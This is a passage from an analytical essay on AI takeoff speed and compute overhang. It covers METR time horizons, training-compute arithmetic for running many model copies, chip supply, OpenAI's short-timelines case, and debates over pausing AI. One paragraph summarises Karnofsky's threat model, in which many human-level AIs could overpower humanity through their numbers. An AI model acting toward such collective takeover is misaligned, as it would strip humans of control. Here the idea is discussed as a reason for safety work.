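If software progress depends on scale, slower chips would slow software too, much as Moravec believed, and would lengthen the interval by less than they otherwise would. But old ideas that failed in smaller tests might also work once hardware is plentiful, so if general AI arrives late, some software improvements could already be available to it.

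A recent measurement shows how fast the combined effect can change. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on a fixed set of text from its own code. Log-perplexity is lower when a model predicts the text better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The trend alone isn't enough to determine how much of this came from more compute and how much from better data or algorithms.

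### Time horizons

Games and image tests have a fixed set of rules, but AI research consists of many different tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time people need. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time the people took. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

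A model with a two-hour horizon can still fail at tasks that take people two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI agents are usually several times faster at the tasks they complete.

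The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that the horizon doubled about every 3.6 months, and that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested when the work is coding or optimization.

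This is faster than the long-run trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the period from 2019 to 2025, but 131 days for models since 2023. Part of such a difference can come from the choice of tasks, since METR's previous task set gave 165 days for the same recent period.

The long tasks are also the hardest to calibrate. By January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but the horizons could be 2.3 times too long or too short. We can therefore be more confident that models are improving quickly than that their horizon is 27 hours.

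METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, while most real jobs depend on earlier conversations and on knowing how a project works. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google released about AI use on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam had to convert scores from a different index, but conversion error is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

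METR's time horizons also have no obvious human maximum, because a mathematician or engineer can work on one problem for years. So unlike chess ratings, they don't give a date when AI passes the best human.

### Mathematics and general ability

Models passed expert level much faster in mathematics than in chess. Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems, in November 2024, when the best models could solve less than 2% of them. In 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. Models had probably passed every individual mathematician's score well before they reached 98%, because the problems come from so many specialties that no one person could solve most of them. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra had already helped to solve long-standing open problems, which are a better test of superhuman ability because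 no human had solved them.

It is easier to train AI in mathematics than in many other kinds of intellectual work, because computers can check the answers. Developers can give a model huge numbers of problems and reward it when it is right. Training a model to choose research directions is harder, because nobody may know for months whether a choice was good.

METR found this weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI ability. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

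Even closely related abilities don't advance together. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on an index of mathematical ability. It scored 164 on the corresponding index for software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 167.

So we can't infer much about when the first general AI will arrive from machines passing the best humans in one field, since its arrival depends on its weakest abilities. If research judgment is the last of these to reach human level, machines could take much longer to go from human level to passing the best humans than in mathematics, because research judgment is hard to score and slow to test.

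On the other hand, by the time only the last ability remained, AI would already be superhuman at mathematics and probably at programming, and many copies could work on whatever was still missing. A crossing that took people decades in chess might take these AIs much less time, unless most of that time went into experiments they couldn't speed up.

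## 2020 onward: training hardware that can run many copies

Developers can improve large language models by using more chips, so few good chips now sit idle for lack of an algorithm. Shulman and Sandberg's scenario, in which fast chips are available before the program to run on them, is therefore out of date.

Two other kinds of overhang appeared instead. In 2020 the technology industry could have paid for far larger training runs than anyone had tried, and a machine large enough to train a model can afterwards run a very large number of copies of it.

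### Money nobody had spent

OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020. In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Andy Jones (2020) called it the first AI system with obvious and immediate economic value, and feared that it would set off projects a hundred times larger within months. By "overhang" Jones meant that people had been able to build transformative AI for some time without realizing it, so the first to try would get something far more capable than anyone expected.

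The argument was that large technology companies could afford to build a much larger model. GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million in compute and perhaps $10 million in labor. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital investment, or very roughly $100 billion in all. A $1 billion project to build a model a hundred times larger than GPT-3 would take only about 1% of that.

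Jones also thought that compute could be much cheaper. A day of computing at 10^15 operations a second cost about $1,000 on Nvidia's data-center chips, but might cost $25 on gaming cards. Jones suspected that other bottlenecks prevented savings that large, since otherwise somebody would have built GPT-3 sooner. With cheaper compute, $1 billion might pay for a thousandfold increase in compute. A government that spent as large a share of the economy as the Apollo program did could pay for another thousandfold increase.

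Nine months later Jones conceded that reality had "substantially undershot my fears." Nobody had announced a model trained with close to a hundred times GPT-3's compute. The money was available, but persuading the people who controlled it was much harder than Jones had expected. In a comment on the post, Gwern explained that Google's AI laboratories did not share OpenAI's belief in scaling, and that DeepMind expected to build general AI piece by piece.

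The hundredfold increase took years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes almost three years. The largest training run Epoch AI had identified by mid-2026, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, about 1,600 times as many as GPT-3. Companies spent the spare money gradually and released many intermediate models, much as chess programmers had done with faster processors.

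Much less spare money is left now. According to figures in Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX*, Amazon, Google and Microsoft planned about $600 billion of capital investment for 2026, ten times what Jones counted for the same three companies. Not all of it is for AI, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI alone committed about $50 billion to compute for the year. Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

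In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at five of the largest cloud companies would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or find new investors. Another tenfold increase would take the three companies' spending to $6 trillion a year, nearly a fifth of the US economy. A government might conceivably pay for that, but no company could make the sudden decision to do so that Jones had feared.

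An AI company could still jump to a much larger model without buying more chips if it moved its experimental chips into one training run and could connect them well enough. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, and only a minority to final training runs.

### How many copies the training compute can run

In a dense model, which uses all of its *N* parameters for every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Running the model therefore costs about 2*N* operations per token. Training adds a second pass through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter, and that pass costs about 4*N*. Training on *D* tokens thus costs about 6*ND* operations. If the owner spends the same amount of compute on running the finished model, it can produce

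$$\frac{6ND}{2N} = 3D\ \text{tokens}$$

Model size cancels out, so only the amount of training data matters. Suppose the developers train on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024. The same compute can then produce 45 trillion tokens. A copy that writes 10 tokens a second produces about 315 million in a year, so the training compute could run about 140,000 copies for a year.

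If training took 100 days, the same machines could run about 520,000 copies at once, because they did that work in under a third of a year.

Ten tokens a second is close to the speed of human thought. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* puts that speed at 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, 45 trillion tokens equal a year's thinking by 750,000 people who work 250 days each. The comparison assumes that a token from the model is worth as much as a token of human thought.

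This is a problem for the proposal to build general AI early. Sandberg expected the largest machine to run only about one copy of a hardware-limited AI at first, with the number of copies then growing only as fast as hardware did. But if that machine also had to train the AI, its owner would start with enough compute for 140,000 copies. Reaching that number from a single copy would take 17 doublings, or more than 25 years at one doubling every 18 months. Under the simple formula for the interval, in which superhuman AI needs as much compute as 1,000 human-level AIs, there would be no interval, however early the software came.

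An early start would still reduce the number of copies somewhat. Developers usually enlarge the model and its training data together, so the data grows roughly with the square root of the training compute. If a general AI took a hundredth of the compute to train, its training hardware could run about a tenth as many copies.

Gwern called this gap the "neural net overhang" in the discussion of Jones's post. One reader found the gap reassuring, since an AI that takes so much compute to train can't quickly retrain itself into something better. Gwern replied that it doesn't have to start again. A trained model can learn new tasks from a few examples, and developers can adapt it to related fields with a small fraction of the original compute. The reader's argument still applies to larger models, because chips can't run copies of the existing model while they are training a larger one.

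### Larger estimates

Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, arrived at a far higher number. The essay uses a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the compute for human-level AI partly by comparison with the brain. Karnofsky assumes a system that takes 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations a second to run:

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}\ \text{per second}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

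The compute used to train the AI could run about 300 million copies of it for a year, more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel.

Since model size cancels out, the difference between 140,000 and 300 million must come from the amount of training data. At 10 tokens a second, 10^14 operations a second would run a model with 5 trillion parameters. Using 10^30 operations to train that model would take about 33 quadrillion tokens, roughly 2,200 times as many as in the example above. People have written far less good text than that. Karnofsky's figure is therefore plausible only if general AI needs huge amounts of some other training, such as practice on problems or text that AI has written.

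Karnofsky argued that AIs no smarter than people could overpower humanity through their numbers and resources, if they all worked toward that goal. If he is right, the time between the first general AI and superhuman AI gives less protection than its length suggests, and people would need to solve the most important safety problems before the first general AI is built.

Epoch AI instead started from actual hardware, estimating that in September 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, enough for about 10^25 operations a day. Together with data on ChatGPT usage, this implied about 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing by 240,000 tokens per human workday gives 80 million "digital workers." A second calculation, based on the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for METR's software tasks, gave 2.4 to 24 million. The combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90% range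 from 400,000 to 300 million.

The older method of dividing compute by the power of a brain, at 10^15 operations a second, would have given only about 100,000.

GPT-5 can't replace 7 million people, because it can do only part of what people do. But unlike in the scenario Shulman and Sandberg imagined, the first general AI would run on chips that had already been running millions of weaker AIs, so the number of AIs might hardly change while the range of work each could do grew.

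Forecasts for the next few years are even higher. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects that around 2027 a company could use its training hardware to run millions of copies of a very powerful AI at 10 to 100 times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run a million superhuman AIs at 50 times human speed, using 6% of its compute.

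| Source | Hardware | AIs it could run |
|---|---|---|
| Training on 15 trillion tokens | The training compute, spread over a year | 140,000 |
| Karnofsky | The training compute, spread over a year | 300 million |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's chips for running models, 2025 | 7 million human equivalents |
| Amodei | Training hardware, about 2027 | Millions, at 10 to 100 times human speed |
| AI 2027 | 6% of one company's compute, end of 2027 | 1 million, at 50 times human speed |

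The forecast for 2027 assumes that AIs will already have made the software much more efficient, so it describes a time well into a takeoff.

### Models that think for longer

Since 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer, so each task takes more tokens. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a METR task that took a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour workday would take between 800,000 and 8 million tokens, compared with 240,000 for human thought. The 45 trillion tokens from the example would then be enough to do a year's work for between 22,500 and 225,000 people, instead of 750,000.

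The first general AI might need far more than that. If it needs 1,000 times as many tokens as a person would to reach human level, the training compute could do the work of only 750 people. General AI would be scarce at first, and its owner would probably save it for the most valuable problems. Takeoff would then regain some of the gradualness that Sandberg had hoped an early AI would bring.

It might not last long, however. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls fivefold to tenfold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold reduction takes three to four years. Epoch AI found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. At the fastest of those rates, a thousandfold reduction would take about a year. Part of these declines may come from developers training models to do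 well on the benchmarks, so the price of general ability could fall more slowly.

An owner with enough compute to run thousands of copies of a human-level AI could instead give all of it to a few copies, which might then do better than any person on some problems. Superhuman work could thus begin while it was still too expensive for most uses, and the interval between the first general AI and superhuman AI would have no clear end.

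### Reinforcement, sparse models and memory

Reinforcement learning raises the number of copies because it adds to the compute used in training. The model attempts a problem many times, and the training program rewards the attempts that succeed. For a model with *N* parameters, producing each token takes about 2*N* operations, and learning from it takes another 6*N*. If a company uses as much compute for this as for the original training, the total doubles and could run 280,000 copies for a year instead of 140,000. But developers also use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length, and the longer reasoning uses up some or all of the gain.

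Mixture-of-experts models are sparse, which means they use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2.6, for example, uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters. This reduces the computation needed for training and for running by about the same factor, so the calculation of 3*D* tokens still holds. The chips must still store all trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes. Many copies can share them, and Epoch AI calculates that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips makes full use of its processors only when it serves about 870 short requests at once. Sparse models therefore suit an owner who wants thousands of copies better than one who has only a few chips.

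Memory limits how many copies the chips can run, especially on long tasks. Each copy keeps a record of the text it is working on, and the chips have to read that record again for every new token. For Kimi K2.6, the record takes about 280 megabytes for a request of 8,000 tokens and about 4.5 gigabytes for one of 128,000 tokens. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second with the shorter requests but only 500 million with the longer ones. At 10 tokens a second per copy, that is enough for 2 billion copies with the shorter requests or 50 million with the longer ones.

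An AI doing a scientist's job would probably need to keep a lot of text in context, so the lower figure is more relevant. It may be somewhat too low, because Epoch AI's model processes every request from the beginning, while a working agent can keep what it has already processed from one step to the next.

Chips also fall short of their rated speed when they serve users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's chips reach only 5% to 30% of it when running models. If training reaches 40%, the same chips can run between an eighth and three quarters of the copies that the simple calculation gives.

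Developers can run even more copies through distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. Gwern noted in a comment on Jones's post that the small model may need only a hundredth of the compute, though how much ability it loses depends on the task. Distillation would help most with routine work. It is less clear that a small model could keep research judgment that the largest model had only just acquired.

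Finally, a company can't give all its chips to copies if it also wants to improve its AI. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that artificial researchers would compete for compute with experiments and with the training of the next model. This is a good reason to expect companies to use fewer copies for research than their chips could run. But the article goes too far in arguing that a company limited by experiments should run no copies at all if their ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers. Copies can use little compute compared with experiments. In the simple example, running 14,000 copies for a year would take a tenth as much compute as the training run.

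### The stock of chips in 2026

Epoch AI measures the world's AI hardware in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total above 15 million at the start of 2026, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* later put it at around 20 million. Most of the underlying estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, according to its *AI Chip Sales*.

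By Epoch AI's count, the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI reported in October that growth in new sales had slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the stock was 15 million at the end of 2025 and sales keep growing at the recent rate, it will be about 40 million at the end of 2026. If each chip can run as many digital workers as in the OpenAI estimate, that hardware could run about 600 million AIs at the level of GPT-5, though the true number could easily be ten times higher or lower.

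No single company controls more than a modest share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that the five leading AI developers together used about 6 million. If OpenAI had obtained every AI chip in the world, its compute would have grown about ninefold, or just over three doublings. A developer could therefore gain far more copies from the gap between the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it than from taking over other companies' data centers.

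Epoch AI finds that the chip performance buyers got per dollar also rose, by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, close to the long-run rate. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Since the compute sold each quarter grew 2.5-fold a year, spending must have grown about 1.7-fold a year. If spending stopped growing, the amount of new compute would still increase by half each year. The total stock would keep growing even if governments had halted large training runs, as long as they had not halted chip production.

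The number of copies can grow faster than raw computing speed, because newer chips also have more memory and faster connections. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while computing speed grew 2.6-fold. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* describes Nvidia's own tests, in which one GB300 chip could support 57.5 agents at once and one older H200 chip only 1.4. Nvidia chose the test to advertise its new chip, so the usual gain is probably smaller.

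There are not enough chips to meet demand. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to produce tokens from a given model was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand was growing roughly tenfold. An owner who wanted more copies of a general AI would have to outbid customers already using the chips for profitable work.

Making more chips quickly is difficult. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* notes that one company in Taiwan makes almost all of them. Each processor must also be packaged with stacks of fast memory, so a shortage of memory or packaging capacity can delay finished chips even when there are enough processors. In *What if we run out of capacity*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz says memory, power, data centers and ordinary processors are all in short supply, and quotes the head of Intel as expecting no relief until 2028.

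Power limits how fast the stock of chips can grow more than it limits how many copies the existing chips can run. OpenAI's computers used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, each of the 7 million digital workers in the earlier estimate would use about 75 watts, less than a human body. But AI already uses tens of gigawatts worldwide, and every large addition needs a new site with its own power supply.

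The largest AI data center known in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, had the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. Meta expects to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s at one site by January 2028. Data centers of this size take about two years to build, so for much of the first two years, the owner of a new general AI could expand only into data centers that others had already planned.

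## 2023 onward: racing, pausing and the compute that builds up

Before 2023, the people who wanted to build general AI early, while hardware was scarce, had little influence over when anyone would build it. In February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made their argument part of the company's strategy. A month later, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest training runs. Critics used the same argument against a pause, warning that chips would accumulate while it lasted and that AI would advance suddenly when it ended.

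### OpenAI's reason to hurry

In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman argues that a gradual transition to a world with general AI is better than a sudden one. OpenAI would release increasingly powerful systems, so that people could learn what the systems do, adapt the economy and pass laws while the stakes were still fairly low.

*Planning for AGI and beyond* gives a reason to hurry. Altman writes that many people at OpenAI consider "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds" the safest combination. If general AI came soon, developers would find it easier to coordinate, and there would be "less of a compute overhang" to speed up the takeoff. A slower takeoff would give people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment.

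Altman thought developers would probably have to slow down together at critical moments, and he expected even a transition that started slowly to go quickly in its final stages. He also suggested that the leading projects might one day agree to limit how fast their training compute grows.

Hadshar and Lintz (2023), in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, tried to make the full case as persuasively as they could, although neither fully accepted it. They conceded that a late general AI with an equally slow takeoff would be better, because people would have more time before it and just as much afterwards. So the case depends on a slow takeoff being more likely if general AI comes early.

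They give two main reasons to think so. First, only a handful of companies could build the most advanced models in 2023. All of them were Western, most took the risks seriously, and their need for compute made them easy to identify. Later there might be more developers, less cautious and harder to find. Second, the supply of compute might jump because of a new chip technology, a surge of investment, or a regulation that held back training while chips accumulated.

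The case also needs a month during takeoff to be worth more than a month before it. Hadshar and Lintz think it is, because researchers could experiment on very powerful systems and governments usually make laws in response to something that has already happened. Suppose that hurrying costs 24 months before general AI, and that a month afterwards is worth three times as much. Hurrying then pays only if it lengthens the interval by more than eight months. (These numbers are invented.)

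Strangely, this reasoning implies that the leading company should train the largest models it can, even though that brings general AI closer. Doing so would use up the spare compute before somebody else could make a sudden jump with it.

Parts of the case are now out of date. The advanced developers are no longer all Western. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

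It's also doubtful that the overhang was small in 2023. There were far fewer AI chips than there are now, so a new general AI could have run fewer copies. But technology companies had hardly begun to spend what they could afford, so its owner could have paid for a much larger model. Since then, the companies have moved closer to their spending limits and the number of chips has grown. Whether an earlier general AI would have meant a slower takeoff depends on which of these changes matters more.

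One reader of Hadshar and Lintz's post objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, and that a company can only choose whether to accelerate. The reader imagined two equally likely worlds. In one, takeoff is fast whatever anyone does, and acceleration lowers humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 0%. In the other, overhangs matter a great deal, and acceleration raises the chance from 5% to 50%. On average, acceleration raises it from 3% to 25%. But nearly all of the gain comes from assuming that acceleration helps enormously in the second world, which the critics deny.

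### Efficiency, patience and races

In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a hardware shortage would not last long. An AI that needs a large share of the world's computers might be clever enough to design better algorithms and chips, and a thousand faster AIs could soon follow. They see plenty of room for improvement because a modern data center uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb.

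Suppose the first general AI needs 100 megawatts, and later improvements bring it down to the 100 watts of a human body. The same power could then run a million copies. At the threefold yearly efficiency gain measured for AI software, those improvements would take more than twelve years, so the objection is strongest if AI speeds up its own improvement. If it doesn't, an early start could still gain several years.

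They also doubt that a rapid series of smarter AIs would teach people how to make a safe one. They think the research steps have to be done in order, and that extra AIs don't shorten the process.

Two months before Altman's essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) considered several arguments for speed. One is that spending on hardware may grow at a fixed rate. Developers who push ahead now would then have to go more slowly later, so powerful AI would arrive at the same time, but people would spend longer with informative systems just short of it. Another is that a developer with a limited lead over its rivals should save its delay for when safety research is most productive. Grace found these arguments plausible but thought they could all go either way.

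Given that, Grace tentatively preferred to slow down. Delaying AI by a year gives eight billion people another year to prepare, so only a tiny fraction of that time has to be useful for the delay to be worthwhile. Politics and public opinion can also change a lot in a year, as they did when Covid spread in early 2020. Slowing a dangerous technology helps on most views of how the world works, whereas racing to build it helps only if a complicated theory is right, and is terrible if the theory is wrong.

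This rightly puts the burden of proof on those who argue for hurrying. If a company hurries, people certainly lose time before the first general AI. They gain time between that AI and superhuman AI only if hardware would otherwise have built up, the company doesn't add to the hardware itself, and the AI doesn't quickly become more efficient.

Grace also questioned whether AI developers are really in a race that they have to run. In a simplified game, two players each decide whether to build AI. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. If anyone builds, there is a probability *p* of a disaster that costs both players 10 units instead. Grace sets *p* at 50%, but the game can be solved for any value:

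$$\text{If the other holds back, build when } 9-20p>0,\ \text{or } p<45\%$$

$$\text{If the other builds, build when } -1-10p>-10,\ \text{or } p<90\%$$

At 50%, each player does best by copying the other. If both hold back, neither gains by switching, so each needs little more than confidence that the other will hold back too.

The payoffs are invented, and human extinction would be a far greater loss than ten times the cost of building an AI. If the disaster is a loss of 100 units, a player whose rival holds back should build only if *p* is below about 8%. But a player whose rival is already building should build at any *p* up to 90%, because in this game the rival has already created the risk. Greater fear of a disaster therefore makes an agreement more stable, but it isn't enough to stop a race that has already begun.

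### OpenAI's chips

In February 2024, the press reported that Altman was talking to investors, including the United Arab Emirates, about raising up to $7 trillion to build many more chips. In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* (2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that this contradicted OpenAI's argument that scarce compute makes takeoff safer. Lovely later added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the overhang argument was an excuse to race ahead.

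OpenAI doesn't seem to have answered this charge directly. A defender could say that chips create no overhang if every new one goes straight to training and running the best AI available, because ability then rises along with the supply. That fairly describes the years before the first general AI. But the chips will still be there when it arrives, and many of them could then run copies of it.

OpenAI has also changed its view of how general AI will arrive. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, it now expects continuous, incremental progress instead of a dramatic breakthrough. In that case a large stock of chips is less alarming, because there would be no sudden breakthrough to exploit it. But this also removes much of the reason to hurry, since progress would be gradual whenever general AI came.

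Altman's promise to slow down at critical moments drew criticism too. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares OpenAI to an oil company that has no plans to stop drilling but intends to do everything right at some indefinite point in the future. Fortune (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily. The promise was therefore not completely empty, although it is much easier for a company to call for others to slow down as well than to slow down itself.

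### What happens during a pause

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No major developer did so.

That September, the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as they can, hosted a debate about pausing AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023) reports that the organizers couldn't find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter. Most people thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big training runs anyway. A pause might also slow algorithmic progress a little, but it wouldn't slow hardware progress, so the companies would get six months of hardware improvements all at once when it ended.

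After a six-month pause, that jump would be small. If the compute available for training grows 3.75-fold a year, it less than doubles in six months. Developers have often used ten times as much compute for a new generation of models as for the last. The objection matters more for longer pauses.

Suppose developers are ready to train the first general AI today, superhuman AI takes 1,000 times as much compute, and compute doubles every year. Without a pause, the interval between the two is ten years. Now suppose governments forbid the training for two years, and afterwards compute doubles every year as before.

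If compute keeps doubling every year during the pause, it grows fourfold. The first general AI arrives two years late, but only eight doublings then remain, so superhuman AI arrives in year 10, as it would have without the pause. If compute instead doubles every 30 months during the pause, it grows 1.7-fold, or 0.8 of a doubling, and superhuman AI arrives a little after year 11.

| Compute during the pause | Growth in two years | Delay to general AI | Delay to superhuman AI | Interval shortened by |
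|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 4-fold | 24 months | None | 24 months |
| Doubles every 30 months | 1.7-fold | 24 months | 14 months | 10 months |
| Doesn't grow | None | 24 months | 24 months | None |

The pause never makes superhuman AI arrive sooner in this example. It can do harm only if people use the time after the first general AI better than the time before it, and Altman's argument also assumes this. With yearly doubling, people gain 24 months before general AI and lose 24 months after it, so the pause does harm if the later months are worth any more than the earlier ones. With doubling every 30 months, they still gain 24 months but lose only 10, so the later months would have to be worth about two and a half times as much for the pause to do harm.

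The example puts the pause at the point where it would shorten the interval most. If general AI were still five years away and compute kept doubling every year, the two-year pause would not change when either general or superhuman AI arrived. Developers would return to the old trend when the pause ended, and the only loss would be the experience people would have gained from using the models that went unbuilt.

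### Who would pay for the chips

When Sandberg discussed slowing Moore's law, chips improved because people wanted better computers for many uses, so a halt in AI research would have had very little effect on chip progress. Now a large part of the spending on the most advanced chips is for AI. If governments stopped companies from training better models, investors might fund fewer new chips, and the supply might grow closer to 1.7-fold in two years than fourfold.

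Epoch AI's figures give a rough idea of how far spending would have to fall. At recent growth rates, the latest year's purchases make up about 70% of the stock of AI chips. If spending stopped growing, the stock would still grow 3.6-fold in two years, because each dollar buys more computing power every year. For it to grow only 1.7-fold, spending would have to fall immediately by about 70% and stay at that level.

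There is some evidence that a pause could cause such a fall. The big cloud companies have less spare money of their own, so they depend increasingly on lenders and investors who expect much better models. The leading developers also use most of their compute for research and training. OpenAI probably used only about a third of its chips to serve customers in late 2025.

Other evidence suggests that companies would keep buying chips during a pause. A ban on training would not remove the unmet demand for existing models. Companies have also signed contracts years ahead, so many of the chips due to arrive during a two-year pause would already be on order when it began.

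So for a two-year pause, fourfold growth seems more accurate than 1.7-fold. But in a ten-year pause, the contracts would run out, and few investors would pay for new factories without the prospect of better AI. Lower demand should therefore limit the overhang most in long pauses, where critics fear it most.

If demand for AI funds chip production, that is another argument against racing. Each successful model attracts money for more chip factories, data centers and power plants, so a company that races to use up the overhang helps to create a larger one.

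### A model in which both strategies backfire

Riché (2023), in *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, offers a simple model of how early spending or a pause affects the maximum speed of takeoff. Capability is the sum of three logarithms:

$$\text{capability}=\log_{10}(\text{investment})+\log_{10}(\text{hardware efficiency})+\log_{10}(\text{software efficiency})$$

Takeoff begins when the total reaches 36, equivalent to 10^36 operations. Each of the three inputs has a fixed pool of possible improvement, which developers gradually use up. Because the threshold is fixed, an extra tenfold increase in investment before takeoff means that hardware and software have contributed tenfold less, and their unused improvements remain available to speed up the takeoff.

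Developers use up a small percentage of each remaining pool every year before takeoff, and about a hundred times that percentage afterwards, adjusted for practical delays. The speed of takeoff is therefore

$$\text{speed}=\sum_{\text{pools}}(\text{amount remaining})\times(\text{rate of use})$$

For software, the rate also rises with the fourth root of investment. A project that spends 100 times as much on training can then run about ten times as many copies. Riché assumes they do only about three times as much research, because they are copies of one another.

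Riché then lets developers use up the investment pool three times as fast before takeoff. The maximum speed rises from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year. Without the effect of the extra copies, it rises only from 25.5 to 28, so most of the increase comes from having more artificial researchers. These speeds are momentary peaks, since the pools shrink as the AIs use them. Riché stresses that only the relative increase is meaningful, because many parameters are arbitrary.

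Riché found that early investment would make the takeoff sharper, having expected the opposite. OpenAI's strategy looks bad in this model if the company reaches general AI early by spending more. A pause looks bad too if it mainly stops research on algorithms, because takeoff would then begin with more software improvements left to find. To soften the takeoff, developers would have to improve software faster relative to their spending.

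Whether a pause backfires in Riché's model depends on what it stops. A cap on large training runs that left software research alone could slow the takeoff. Developers would have to reach general AI with better methods and less compute, so they would have used up more of the possible software improvements by the time takeoff began.

The model measures only the peak speed, so it doesn't count the extra time a pause adds before takeoff. One commenter on the post noted that the investment pool isn't fixed but grows with spending on AI chips, which doubles every couple of years. Companies that spend early leave the pool less time to grow, which helps Altman's case. Another commenter pointed out that the technical maximum matters only if nobody controls the pace, since with strong enough coordination people could go far more slowly than the technology allows.

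### How a pause ends

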